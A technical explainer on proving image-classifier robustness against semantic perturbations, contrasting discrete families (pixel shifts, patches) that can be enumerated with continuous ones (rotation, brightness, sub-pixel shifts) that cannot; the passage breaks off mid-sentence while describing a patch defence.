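# Discrete and continuous semantic perturbations, and why continuous parameters cannot be enumerated in verification

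## Image classifiers, semantic changes and what verification must prove

A semantic perturbation is a change to an image that a person can name, such as shifting it sideways, covering part of it, changing its hue or rotating it by a few degrees. Its parameters are the numbers that set how much of the change is applied. Neural network verification means trying to prove that a network gives acceptable outputs for every input in a set, including inputs nobody has run. In *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019) applied verification to a range of these changes, which they divided into those whose parameters move in separate steps and those whose parameters vary continuously. They wrote that the continuous family "cannot be enumerated", meaning that nobody can establish robustness by running the network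 on every image such a change can produce.

In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) aim to verify networks that detect the runway as an aircraft lands, when small rotations and changes of scale are part of normal operation.

### Scores and the margin

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of pixels. Each pixel holds one brightness number in a grey-scale image, or three numbers in a colour image, for red, green and blue. Each number is usually a whole number from 0 to 255, which software usually divides by 255 before passing the image to a network, so black becomes 0 and white becomes 1. In *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), Albarghouthi takes his image examples from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each digit measures 28 by 28 pixels, so the network receives 784 numbers between 0 and 1. Verifiers generally let each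 of these numbers take any real value in that interval, not just the 256 values that stored pixels usually allow.

A classifier f turns the list into one score per class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. Suppose a network gives a handwritten 7 the scores 4.1 for "7", 3.3 for "9" and 2.6 for "1", with every other digit lower. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, here 4.1 − 3.3 = 0.8. The answer is right as long as the margin is positive; at zero or below, another class has tied or won. Many networks convert their scores into probabilities at the end, but this preserves their order, so the sign of the margin stays the same.

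Write g(x, ε) for the image that results when a perturbation with parameters ε acts on the image x. The parameters may be a single number, such as an angle, or several. For contrast and brightness Mohapatra and colleagues use two, call them a and b: each pixel value v becomes (1 + a)·v + b, cut off at 0 and 1. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.05, a pixel at 0.6 moves to 0.71, while a pixel at 0.95 would reach 1.095 and stops at 1. Hold the image x fixed, and the margin depends on ε alone:

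m(ε) = min over j ≠ c of [ f_c(g(x, ε)) − f_j(g(x, ε)) ]

Here f_j is the score of class j and c is the correct class. (Mohapatra and colleagues take c to be whatever class the network assigns to the unperturbed image, whereas Cohen and colleagues take the true class and assume that the network starts out right. For an image that the network gets right to begin with, the two readings coincide.) The network is locally robust at x, for a set E of allowed parameters, if

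m(ε) > 0 for every ε in E.

The statement is called "local" because it concerns one image, so a proof about this 7 covers no other 7. A certificate is a range of parameters for which the statement has been proved. Mohapatra and colleagues look for the largest certificate, which is given by the greatest δ such that the margin stays positive for all ε of size up to δ.

Robustness requires only that the classifier's answer stay the same where it should. Verifiers have no full specification of correct classification because, as Albarghouthi points out, nobody can write down mathematically what it means to recognise a cat. Someone must still choose E sensibly, because a 6 rotated through 180 degrees becomes a 9. If E allowed that rotation, a network that answered "6" at every angle would satisfy the formula and be wrong.

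### Finding one failure, excluding all of them

An attack looks for a single ε in E with m(ε) ≤ 0, a counterexample that proves the network is not robust on E. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) attacked standard classifiers by combining rotations of up to 30 degrees with shifts of up to roughly a tenth of the image in each direction. They tried 775 combinations per image (31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts) and counted an image as misclassified if the classifier failed on any of them. Accuracy fell from 99% to 26% on MNIST, from 93% to 3% on CIFAR10's small colour photographs, and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet's larger ones.

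Verification, by contrast, must exclude every counterexample in E. An attack that finds nothing has excluded only the parameter values it tried, and the same is true of a fine grid of values. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built a set of test problems with counterexamples that attacks miss. They trained 26 networks to give wrong answers on particular inputs and right ones nearly everywhere around them, then discarded every case in which a strong attack could find a failure. This left 206 counterexamples. The perturbations in these tests are small independent changes to each input number, not semantic ones, but the same reasoning applies to semantic perturbations.

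*SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) describes attack and verification as approaching the same quantity from two sides. Suppose an attack breaks a classifier at a rotation of 12 degrees, and a verifier proves that no rotation up to 9 degrees breaks it. The classifier then first fails at some angle between 9 and 12 degrees.

A verifier is sound if it never declares a network robust when it is not, and complete if, given enough time, it always decides whether the property holds. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) defines the same terms by an algorithm's output: a sound algorithm produces only genuine counterexamples and valid proofs, and a complete one produces a counterexample or a proof for any network in finite time. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a program that always answers "don't know" is sound. Many practical verifiers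 are sound but incomplete, so a verdict of "not verified" may mean that the network is fragile or only that the proof method is too imprecise. Completeness is much harder to achieve. Li and colleagues note that complete verification is NP-complete, which in practice means that the worst-case running time of the known methods grows exponentially with the size of the network.

A verification method can also be sound in theory but have an unsound implementation. Zhou and colleagues ran well-established verifiers on their planted cases and found bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. They also report that Marabou appeared to verify 100% of one set of problems in the field's annual competition in 2023, but the result later proved unsound because of trouble with an external solver. Arithmetic is another source of error. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification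 is a Programming Language Challenge*, point out that verification may use real numbers where training used floating-point numbers, which computers round to a fixed precision, so a proof about the idealised network may not hold exactly for the program that runs.

### The ball of pixel changes

Much of the work on verification concerns changes in which every pixel's value may change slightly, independently of the rest. Researchers measure the size of such a change with an ℓp norm. The ℓ∞ distance between two images is the largest change in any one pixel. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. All images within distance r of x form the ℓp ball of radius r around x, and the usual robustness question is whether the margin stays positive throughout that ball. Mohapatra and colleagues observe that these pixel changes are a special case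 of g(x, ε), with one parameter for each input number. Changing an MNIST digit this way takes 784 parameters, while rotating it takes one.

Such balls describe semantic changes poorly. For example, suppose a 28 by 28 image has 14 black columns (pixel value 0) on the left and 14 white columns (pixel value 1) on the right. Shifting it one pixel to the right and filling the gap with black barely changes how it looks, but the 28 pixels in column 15 go from 1 to 0. The ℓ∞ distance between the two images is therefore 1, the maximum possible. An ℓ∞ ball around the original that is large enough to contain the shifted image contains every image, so only a classifier that gives all images the same answer could be robust on it.

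The ℓ2 norm does somewhat better here. The one-pixel shift moves the picture a distance of √28, about 5.3, and the ball of that radius leaves out most images. But it contains every picture made by flipping 28 pixels of the original, which is enough to draw a white line from top to bottom through the black half. Dimming the whole white half by 0.1 moves the picture only about 2.0, less than half as far as the one-pixel shift.

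One can instead give each pixel exactly the range it needs, so the 28 pixels of column 15 may take any value from 0 to 1 and the rest stay fixed. Each pixel in the column still varies independently of the others. Counting only pure black and white, the set contains 2²⁸ pictures, about 268 million, but the shift produces only two of them. A verifier that uses this larger set has to prove the classifier right on all of it, and may fail because of pictures that no shift produces.

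The mismatch between ℓp distance and perceived similarity is well known. Engstrom and colleagues accept that images close in an ℓp norm look alike, but point out that images can also look alike when they are far apart in that norm, as after a small rotation or translation. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) adds that a small ℓp change can considerably alter what a person sees, for instance by removing important edges. More elaborate measures do not necessarily help. According to *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric* (2022), people do not notice a one-pixel shift, yet it reversed the results of existing similarity measures, including one trained on human judgements.

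### Filling in the pixels after a rotation

A shift by one whole pixel copies each value from one place in the grid to another. But to compute a pixel of a rotated image, software traces that pixel's position back to the original, and, as *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022) notes, that position may not have whole-number coordinates. An interpolation rule must then supply the value, and the choice of rule is part of the definition of g.

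Suppose the position falls among four neighbouring pixels with these levels on the 0 to 255 scale:

| | left | right |
|---|---|---|
| top | 40 | 200 |
| bottom | 80 | 120 |

Let u and v be the distances, in pixels, across from the left column and down from the top row. At u = v = 0.25, nearest-neighbour interpolation copies the closest pixel, the top left, and gives 40. Bilinear interpolation takes a weighted average of all four pixels. A quarter of the way along the top row, from 40 to 200, the value is 80, and a quarter of the way along the bottom row, from 80 to 120, it is 90. A quarter of the way down from 80 to 90 gives 82.5. *TSS* (2020) writes the same calculation using four weights, here 0.5625 for the top left pixel, 0.1875 each for the top right and bottom left, and 0.0625 for the bottom right.

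Now let the position drift to the right. The nearest-neighbour value stays at 40 until u passes 0.5 and then jumps to 200. The bilinear value moves at once: at u = 0.26 it is already 83.8. Multiplied out, the bilinear rule for this patch is

value = 40 + 160u + 40v − 120uv

which is a straight line in u alone or in v alone, but a curve once both change together, because of the product uv. Under rotation both do change together, and each depends on the sine and cosine of the angle.

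Cohen and colleagues call bilinear interpolation the most common choice, but for rotations Mohapatra and colleagues weight each pixel by 1 minus its straight-line distance from the position, ignore pixels more than one unit away, and divide by the sum of the weights. On the patch above, this gives about 79.3. So "rotate by 10 degrees" defines a single image only once the interpolation rule is fixed, and a certificate for one rule does not automatically hold for another.

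### Why ReLU networks are piecewise linear

The shape of the function a classifier computes comes from its layers. A typical layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, sums the products, adds a constant, and passes each result z through an activation function. The most common activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as max(0, z), which turns −1.3 into 0 and leaves 2.1 unchanged. Its graph is two straight lines that meet at a corner.

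Stacking such layers gives more corners and no curves. Take a toy network with one input z and two ReLUs, whose output is

1 − 4·max(0, z − 0.2) + 6·max(0, z − 0.6)

Below z = 0.2, both ReLUs give 0 and the output stays at 1. Between 0.2 and 0.6, only the first is active, and the output falls with slope −4 until it reaches −0.6. Above 0.6, both are active, the slope is −4 + 6 = 2, and the output rises to 0.2 at z = 1. If this output were a margin, the network would classify correctly at both ends of the range but misclassify between 0.45 and 0.9.

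For a given input, each ReLU is either off or on. Once this on/off pattern is fixed, the whole network is a single linear formula. With n ReLUs there are at most 2ⁿ patterns, many of which never occur, and each that does occur covers its own region of input space. The network is therefore piecewise linear. The margin is also piecewise linear, because it is the smallest of several differences between piecewise linear functions, and taking the smallest can add corners but leaves each piece linear.

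All this holds for the margin as a function of the pixels. Its shape as a function of ε also depends on g. When only brightness changes, each pixel value changes linearly until it is clipped at 0 or 1, so m(ε) also consists of straight pieces. When an image rotates under bilinear interpolation, the pixel values follow curves, and the margin generally curves between its corners. Under nearest-neighbour interpolation, the pixel values jump, and the margin can jump too.

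## What makes a perturbation discrete or continuous

Mohapatra and colleagues sort semantic changes by the values their parameters may take. A change with k parameters comes with k sets, I₁ to I_k, each holding the values open to one parameter. All the images the change can make out of x form its attack space:

Ω(x) = { g(x, ε₁, …, ε_k) : εᵢ in Iᵢ for each i }

A perturbation is discretely parameterised if its parameters take values from discrete sets, with gaps between neighbouring values, like the whole numbers. It is continuously parameterised if its parameters can take any value in an interval of real numbers.

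| Perturbation | What the parameters set | Number of parameters | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | horizontal and vertical shift | 2 | discrete |
| Occlusion | two coordinates of a square patch, and its side length | 3 | discrete |
| Hue | movement around the colour wheel | 1 | continuous |
| Saturation | change in colourfulness | 1 | continuous |
| Lightness | movement towards black or white | 1 | continuous |
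| Brightness and contrast | an amount added and a factor multiplied | 2 | continuous |
| Rotation | angle | 1 | continuous |

For translation, the two sets are {0, 1, …, r} and {0, 1, …, t}, where r and t are the image's width and height in pixels. These sets allow a shift in only one direction along each axis, but adding negative whole numbers would leave them discrete. A discrete set can be infinite, like the set of all whole numbers, but these two are finite because an image shifted by more than its width or height is entirely outside the frame.

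The size of a perturbation is the norm of its parameters, regardless of how much the pixels change. A shift of three pixels across and four down has size 5 in the ℓ2 norm, even on a blank image. Size also depends on the units. Mohapatra and colleagues rescale the colour wheel from 360 degrees to the range 0 to 6, so a hue change of size 1 is a turn of 60 degrees, whereas a rotation of size 1, measured in degrees, is barely visible. For occlusion, the norm of all three parameters (the side length and two coordinates) would make little sense, because it would depend on where the patch is. A patch of side 2 on an MNIST digit would have size 2 in the top left corner, at (0, 0), and size 36.8 in the opposite corner, at (26, 26). Mohapatra and colleagues report only the side length in their experiments.

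A numerically small change can also be hard to certify. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a verification procedure that limits each change by a numerical budget δ. For shear, which slants the picture, it certified 76 of 100 correctly classified images at δ = 0.1 and only 4 at δ = 0.2.

The ℓp ball has one parameter for each input number. Each parameter ranges over an interval of real numbers, so the ball is a continuous family under this definition. Since g(x, ε) = x + ε, the ℓp norm of the parameters is the ℓp distance between the original and perturbed inputs.

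### Shifts smaller than a pixel

Translation stands in the discrete column because Mohapatra and colleagues move images by whole pixels. Interpolation removes that restriction. Take a row of four pixels with the values 0, 0, 1, 1 and shift it to the right, filling the gap with black. A whole-pixel shift gives 0, 0, 0, 1. Under bilinear interpolation, a shift by a fraction s of a pixel gives

0, 0, 1 − s, 1

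for any s from 0 to 1. At half a pixel the third value is 0.5, a grey that no whole-pixel shift of this row can produce. The two whole-pixel cases, s = 0 and s = 1, are the ends of an interval that contains infinitely many different rows.

Allowing half-pixel steps lengthens the list of shifts to 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and so on, but the family is still discrete because there are gaps between them. The family becomes continuous when s may be any real number in an interval. Michaeli and Soudry (2025) define translation this way in *Alias-Free ViT*. They treat a row of pixels as samples from the only smooth curve that passes through those values and has no detail too fine for the pixel spacing to capture. Shifting the row by Δ, which may be any real number, means sliding the curve by Δ and sampling it again at the pixel positions.

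Michaeli and Soudry's experiments also show that a network can be robust to the discrete family but not to the continuous one. They trained image classifiers on ImageNet and measured how often the prediction stayed the same after a random shift, with pixels that left one edge re-entering at the other. Two of the networks used adaptive polyphase sampling, a technique designed to make predictions independent of whole-pixel shifts, and their predictions never changed under those shifts. Under half-pixel shifts, predictions stayed the same 87.5% of the time for the smaller network and 94.0% for the larger. The smaller network's accuracy was 68.4% on unshifted images and did not drop under the worst whole-pixel shift they tried for each image, but it fell to 62.9% under the worst shift on a half-pixel grid. A complete and correct check of every whole-pixel shift would therefore have passed images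 that the network misclassifies after a half-pixel shift.

Applying two interpolated shifts in turn also does not give the same result as one shift by their total. Shifting the row 0, 0, 1, 1 by half a pixel gives 0, 0, 0.5, 1, and shifting that by another half gives 0, 0, 0.25, 0.75. A single shift by one whole pixel gives 0, 0, 0, 1. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, likewise explain that rotating an image by some angle and then back does not restore the original, because each step interpolates. A parameter value therefore describes a change to one particular starting image. Suppose someone receives a photograph already rotated by 5 degrees and proves that a classifier gives the same answer for every further rotation of up to 5 degrees either way. That does not prove that the original photograph gets the same answer,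 since rotating back by 5 degrees produces a slightly different picture.

### Patches that fall between pixels

A piece of tape on a road sign need not line up with the camera's pixels. *OccRob* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) therefore lets the position of an occluding patch be any pair of real numbers. It treats the patch as a small grid of pixels laid over the image's grid, possibly out of step with it. For each image pixel, it computes an occlusion factor from 0 to 1 that expresses how far the patch covers that pixel. A factor of 0 leaves the pixel unchanged, a factor of 1 replaces it with the patch's colour, and a factor in between moves it that fraction of the way from its old value to the patch's colour.

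Their worked example is a grey-scale image of two rows and two columns, with a black patch the size of one pixel:

| | left | right |
|---|---|---|
| top | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| bottom | 0.55 | 0.72 |

When the patch lies exactly on the top right pixel, that pixel goes from 0.6 to 0 and the others keep their values. Sliding the patch half a pixel down gives both pixels on the right an occlusion factor of 0.5, so they become 0.3 and 0.36. When the position consists of whole numbers, every factor is 0 or 1, and the rule just paints over some pixels and leaves the rest unchanged. The occlusion that Mohapatra and colleagues list as discrete is thus a special case of the one in *OccRob*.

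Guo and colleagues compute the factor from the distance between pixels, measured along the rows plus along the columns. A patch pixel affects an image pixel only if this distance is less than 1, and the effect shrinks steadily as the distance grows. Other rules can give different images. If the one-pixel patch is at the exact centre of the image, half a row and half a column away from every pixel, all four distances are 1, so all four factors are 0 and the black patch changes nothing. If the factor were instead the share of each pixel's area that the patch overlaps, it would be a quarter everywhere, and the image would darken to 0.3 and 0.45 in the top row and about 0.41 and 0.54 in the bottom row. Both rules agree at every whole-pixel position. Unlike a discrete model, a continuous model of occlusion must therefore define what happens between these positions.

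The patch's colour can vary too. In what Guo and colleagues call a uniform occlusion, every pixel of the patch has the same colour. In a multiform occlusion, each covered pixel can change independently by up to some threshold in either direction from its original value. A 5 by 5 multiform patch has 25 colour parameters on a grey-scale image and 75 on a colour image, besides the two for its position. Guo and colleagues tested a network for MNIST digits on 30 images with multiform patches of this size. Some patch changed the network's answer on 5 of the images when the covered pixels could change by up to 0.05, and on 22 when they could change by up to 0.40.

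### Blur and other mixed cases

Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted combination of the pixels around it, and the grid of weights is called the kernel. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) blurs images by averaging over a square and takes the side of the square as the parameter. Since the side is a whole number of pixels, the family of blurs is discrete. For example, a single white pixel in a black row becomes three pixels at one third of its brightness if the average runs over three pixels, or four pixels at one quarter if it runs over four, and the family contains no blur between these two.

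Gaussian blur gives nearby pixels more weight than distant ones, and its parameter is a width σ that can be any positive real number. For a kernel of three pixels in a row, as σ grows from 0.5 to 0.6, the central weight falls smoothly from about 0.79 to about 0.67, and the two outer weights rise to make up the difference. Software often lets the user set both the kernel size, which is discrete, and σ, which is continuous.

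Many realistic families mix discrete and continuous parameters. Suppose a patch can sit only at whole-pixel positions while its shade of grey takes any value from 0 to 1. The parameter sets are neither all discrete nor all intervals, so the two-way division that Mohapatra and colleagues draw does not strictly cover the family. For verification, one continuous parameter is enough to treat the family as continuous, because even a complete list of positions leaves an interval of greys to check at each one. Listing the positions still helps, because a 5 by 5 patch has 576 of them on an MNIST digit, and the task splits into 576 problems with a single continuous parameter each.

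The size of a perturbation family can be hard to interpret when the family combines discrete and continuous parameters. Guo and colleagues give the search space for multiform occlusion as m × n × (2ε)^(w×h), where m and n are the dimensions of the image, w and h are those of the patch, and ε is the colour threshold. For a 5 by 5 patch on an MNIST digit with a threshold of 0.05, this comes to about 8 × 10⁻²³, which cannot be a number of cases. The factor m × n counts positions, but (2ε)^(w×h) is the volume of a 25-dimensional box with sides of length 0.1, which contains infinitely many colourings.

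### Changes that people name in words

Semantic changes such as "make the car blue" and "add a dust storm" have no numerical value. *SEFAR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) tests vision systems against changes of this kind. The user arranges the relevant features in a tree, where one path might go from the vehicle in front to its type to "truck". A diffusion model, which generates images by gradually refining random noise, edits the photograph to change the chosen feature and keep the rest. One requirement tested was that a self-driving car should not accelerate when another vehicle is within ten metres ahead in the same lane. Repainting that vehicle blue, green or teal consistently led to failures.

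Running the network once for each name in a tree of features would not enumerate the family, even though the tree looks discrete and is finite at any moment. The editing step is not deterministic, so asking twice for a blue car can produce two different blue cars, and the name "blue" stands for all of them. The tree can also grow during testing. The system added teal after analysing which edited images had caused failures. Counting the diffusion model's random noise among the parameters would make g a proper function again, but the family would then be continuous with a very large number of parameters. Mozumder and colleagues offer their system as a way of finding failures, which does not require a complete list.

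Other researchers train a model to attach numbers to such features. Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, alter photographs of faces with a neural network G(x, a), where each entry of a is a real number tied to one attribute. For facial hair, a value of zero or below means none and a positive value means some. The network learned how a beard changes the pixels from examples, without a hand-written formula. The family is still continuous by the definition of Mohapatra and colleagues, since G serves as their g and the entries of a range over intervals. G accepts any value between those for glasses and no glasses, including values whose pictures have no ordinary description. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that attributes cannot be perfectly separated, so changing the number for one may alter another, which makes these numbers less tidy than an angle.

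Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, derive a continuous parameter from words without training a new model for each change. A vision-language model maps images and sentences to points on a high-dimensional sphere, and assigns an image to the class whose description is closest. Two descriptions, such as "a photo of a gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza", span a plane in this space. Yang and colleagues rotate the component of the image's point that lies in this plane through an angle φ and leave the rest unchanged. They can calculate exactly where the nearest class changes. For one picture of a gyoza, with φ rescaled to run from 0 to 1, rotating the point towards "triangular" changed the classification from "gyoza" to "samosa" at 0.77, and rotating it towards "soft" changed the classification to "dumplings" at 0.63.

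These certificates cover a whole interval of a change that was first described by an adjective. But the interval consists of points on the sphere, and the method does not generate an image of a gyoza that is 77% triangular. Yang and colleagues assume that closeness on the sphere measures how strongly an image has a property, so the certificate covers real triangular gyoza only as far as that assumption holds.

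A single image generator can produce both discrete and continuous perturbations. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) examines classifiers that first decide which named concepts an image shows and then choose a class from those concepts. Its test images come from a generator with two sets of controls. The researchers add random real-valued noise to the generator's internal description of the image in one set of tests, and switch named concepts on or off in the other. Ten such switches would give 1,024 combinations, whereas the noise ranges over a continuum.

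### Whether the label belongs to the change or to its model

In each of these cases, the label depends on how someone has written the change down. Mohapatra and colleagues treat translation as discrete, while Cohen and colleagues group it with rotation, scaling and shearing among the geometric changes that their method for continuous ranges addresses. Rotation becomes discrete if the only angles allowed are 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. The family then has four members, and every pixel of a square image lands exactly on a pixel position, so no interpolation is needed. Pei and colleagues use the same formula for g in both scaling and reflection, multiplying a pixel's horizontal coordinate by one number and its vertical coordinate by another. The two transformations differ only in the sets I₁ and I₂. In scaling the two numbers are continuous, while in reflection each is 1 or −1 and at least one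 is −1, which leaves three cases.

The parameter sets alone do not determine which images are possible, because g can map different parameter values to the same image. Pei and colleagues also allow the length of a shift to be any real number, but they round the resulting coordinates to whole pixels, so shifts of 3.2 and 3.4 pixels produce the same image. This family has a continuous parameter but produces the same images as the discrete family of whole-pixel shifts. Fischer and colleagues write that listing the images in this way relies on nearest-neighbour interpolation and becomes infeasible with bilinear interpolation. Whether a perturbation is discrete or continuous therefore depends on how it is modelled, including the allowed parameter values, the interpolation rule and any rounding.

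The right model still depends on the use. When software crops stored photographs at whole-pixel boundaries, the whole-pixel model of translation is exact. A continuous model would add blurred in-between images that the software never makes, and a sound verifier might reject a network because of them even though the network would have been safe in use. When a camera moves, the scene can shift by any fraction of a pixel. *Alias-Free Convnets* (2023) describes such shifts as common in real applications. Leaving them out by using a whole-pixel model is the worse mistake, because the proof is correct but does not apply to most of the images the camera will record.

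### Size in pixels and number of parameters

Continuity is easy to confuse with how far a perturbation moves the image in pixel space or how many parameters it has. Consider again the 28 by 28 image whose left half is black and right half white, with pixel values limited to the range from 0 to 1.

| Change | Parameters | Kind | Greatest ℓ2 distance from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| A one-pixel black patch at any whole-pixel position | 2 | discrete | 1 |
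| Each pixel either inverted or left alone | 784 | discrete | 28 |
| Brightness raised or lowered by up to 0.01 | 1 | continuous | about 0.2 |
| Brightness lowered by up to 0.5 | 1 | continuous | about 9.9 |
| Each pixel changed independently by up to 0.01 | 784 | continuous | about 0.28 |

Both discrete and continuous perturbations can be unnoticeable or drastic. Mohapatra and colleagues stress that semantic changes usually move an image far in pixel space, but that distance doesn't determine whether the possible images can be listed. For example, lowering the brightness by any amount up to 0.01 is almost invisible, but there are infinitely many such amounts.

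A family needs only one continuous parameter to be continuous, as Mohapatra and colleagues point out with the example of a single rotation angle. A family with hundreds of parameters can still be finite. For example, inverting or keeping each of 784 pixels gives 2⁷⁸⁴ combinations, a number with 237 digits. This family is discrete, so its images could in principle be listed, but no computer could run a classifier on all of them. The number of parameters does affect how hard a family is to handle. Joshi and colleagues found that their attacks on a face classifier succeeded more often when they could adjust more attributes at once.

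## Checking every case of a discrete family

When a perturbation can produce only finitely many images, running a classifier on every image and checking its outputs is enough to verify it. This requires no knowledge of how the classifier works. Mohapatra and colleagues check translation and occlusion this way and call it "direct enumeration".

### The procedure and its guarantee

Enumeration starts from an image x, its correct class c and a finite list of parameter values, and repeats four steps:

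1. Take the next value ε from the list.
2. Build the image g(x, ε).
3. Run the classifier on that image and compute the margin.
4. If the margin is zero or negative, stop and report ε as a counterexample. Otherwise go back to step 1, and report "robust" when the list runs out.

The procedure is sound because it reports "robust" only after finding a positive margin for every image on the list. It is complete because the list is finite, so the procedure always ends with a counterexample or a proof. Both properties hold only for the listed images.

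Step 3 uses only the classifier's scores, not its weights, activation functions or number of layers, so the same program can check a small ReLU network or a commercial model running on someone else's server. If the server returns only the winning class, the check is slightly weaker, because a tie broken in favor of class c would pass.

The total time is the number of cases multiplied by the time for one run. A bigger network makes each run longer, but the time does not grow exponentially, as it does for complete verifiers that must cover a whole region of inputs. Enumeration also avoids the gap between real-number proofs and floating-point programs that Cordeiro and colleagues describe, if it runs the deployed program with the same preprocessing and that program always gives the same answer for the same image.

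Checking the cases in order of size also finds the largest certificate. Suppose a classifier fails when a digit moves two pixels right and three down, a shift of size √13 (about 3.61), but reads it correctly after every smaller shift. The next smaller size possible for a whole-pixel shift is √10, so the largest certificate covers all shifts of size up to √10. Counting the zero shift, 13 shifts to the right and down are that small and two have size √13, so the search takes at most 15 runs. This leaves no gap between the attack and the proof, unlike the earlier rotation example, which left a gap between 9 and 12 degrees.

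### Counting shifts and patches

For a 28 by 28 image, Mohapatra and colleagues allow shifts of 0 to 28 pixels to the right and 0 to 28 down, which gives 29 × 29 = 841 cases. In 57 of these, at least one shift is 28 and the picture leaves the frame. If black fills the gap, all 57 produce the same black image, so the family contains at most 785 different images. No classifier can pass every case for every digit, because it gives the black image the same label whichever digit was there before. The useful result is therefore the smallest shift that causes a failure. Allowing shifts to the left and up too raises the count to 57 × 57 = 3,249.

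A square patch of side s fits inside the same image at (29 − s)² whole-pixel positions. There are 784 positions for a single pixel and one for a patch that covers everything. Over all sides, the total is

1² + 2² + … + 28² = (28 × 29 × 57) / 6 = 7,714.

Mohapatra and colleagues give wider ranges. Each coordinate of the patch's top left corner runs from 0 to 28 and the side runs from 1 to 28, which makes 23,548 combinations. The extra combinations are patches that extend past the right or bottom edge, or lie wholly outside the image. A square that extends past an edge can cover a non-square rectangle of the image, so some of these combinations produce images that no complete square produces.

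The number of placements grows roughly with the cube of the image's width. A 224 by 224 image, a common size for ImageNet classifiers, has 3,771,600 placements, about 489 times as many as the smaller image. At 10,000 images a second, checking them all takes less than a second for the small image and just over six minutes for the large one, although a network for larger images usually also takes longer per run.

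### What enumeration achieved in 2019

Mohapatra and colleagues enumerated shifts and patches for eight networks trained on MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and German traffic signs from GTSRB. Shift sizes below are measured in the ℓ2 norm.

| Dataset | Networks | Average shift, in pixels | Average patch side, in pixels | Run time, in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | 4.1 to 5.5 | 10.6 to 11.6 | 0.44 to 0.71 |
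| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 2.8 to 4.5 | 3.3 to 3.4 | 0.66 to 1.36 |
| GTSRB | 1 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 0.14 to 0.39 |

A patch of side 11 covers about 15% of an MNIST digit, while one of side 3.3 covers only about 1% of a CIFAR-10 photograph. These sizes are averages, so some images tolerate only much smaller patches. The figures also do not cover digits that move left or up.

Mohapatra and colleagues used 200 random test images and "random targeted attacks". In a targeted attack, only one chosen wrong class counts as a failure. If the enumeration used the same rule, the averages would be at least as large as they would be if any wrong class counted.

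The run times show that enumeration took little computation for the networks of the time. Mohapatra and colleagues used a rented machine with 24 virtual processors, and their largest network had six layers of 2,048 neurons. Their CIFAR-10 networks classified only 60 to 70% of ordinary test images correctly. A larger and more accurate network would take longer per image, but the number of images to check would stay the same.

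### Combined changes

Mohapatra and colleagues warn that the computation needed for enumeration "grows combinatorially" when an attacker can combine several discrete changes. If an attacker can shift a digit and then cover a square of it with a patch, a verifier must check every pairing of the 841 shifts with the 7,714 patches.

| Family | Cases at 28 × 28 | Cases at 224 × 224 |
|---|---|---|
| One shift | 841 | 50,625 |
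| One patch | 7,714 | 3,771,600 |
| One shift, then one patch | 6,487,474 | about 190 billion |
| Two patches of the same colour | 29,756,755 | about 7 trillion |

Checking every combination of a shift followed by a patch, at 10,000 images a second, takes about 11 minutes for one small image and about 221 days for one large image. The counts for two patches include each pair once, regardless of order, and include pairs in which both patches coincide. Adding a third patch brings the total for the small image to about 77 billion cases, which would take roughly three months to check.

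Some of these cases produce identical images, for instance when one patch hides another, and a program that recognises duplicates can skip them. Reversing the order of the changes adds new cases, because a patch applied before the shift moves with the digit and may end up partly outside the frame.

### Patches with any pattern

All these counts are for a patch of one fixed colour, but an attacker who prints a sticker can also choose its pattern. A 5 by 5 patch on a colour image has 75 numbers, each with 256 possible levels, so there are about 10¹⁸⁰ patterns at every position. The positions are still easy to list, so verifiers can check each one in turn and handle the patterns in some other way.

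In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) check every patch position with interval bound propagation. For each position, they let the covered pixels take any value from 0 to 1 and fix the rest. They then compute lower and upper limits for each neuron, layer by layer, and end with a lower limit on the margin that holds for every pattern the patch could contain. An n by n patch has (m − n + 1)² positions on an m by m image, so a 5 by 5 patch on a 32 by 32 image requires 784 computations, one per position.

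Many of these proofs are similar, so parts of them can be reused to save time. Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues (2021) do this in *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification*, where they count 729 separate proofs for a 2 by 2 patch on one MNIST digit. They first prove that small changes to every pixel do not alter the network's classification, and store the ranges of values that these changes produce at an inner layer. If the ranges for a patch lie inside the stored ones at that layer, the rest of the proof applies to the patch too. In a five-layer network, with pixel changes of up to 0.1, the ranges for 61% of the sampled patches fitted inside at the first layer and 83% at the fifth, though a match at a later layer saves less work.

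Another approach, used in *PatchCleanser* (2021), is to blank out parts of the image with masks somewhat larger than the patch, placed so that at least one mask hides the patch wherever it is. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, apply this to 32 by 32 pixel images of traffic signs. Against a 5 by 5 patch, they use 36 masks of 9 by 9 pixels, at positions five pixels apart. One mask fully covers the patch at 25 positions, and together the masks cover it at all 784 possible positions.

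To certify a sign, they run the classifier on the clean image under every pair of masks, including each mask paired with itself. This makes 36 × 37 / 2 = 666 runs, and the procedure stops at the first error. If all 666 answers are correct, no patch of that size can make the defended classifier answer wrongly, whatever its pattern. The proof in *PatchCleanser* follows the steps that the defence takes when it receives an image that may contain a patch:

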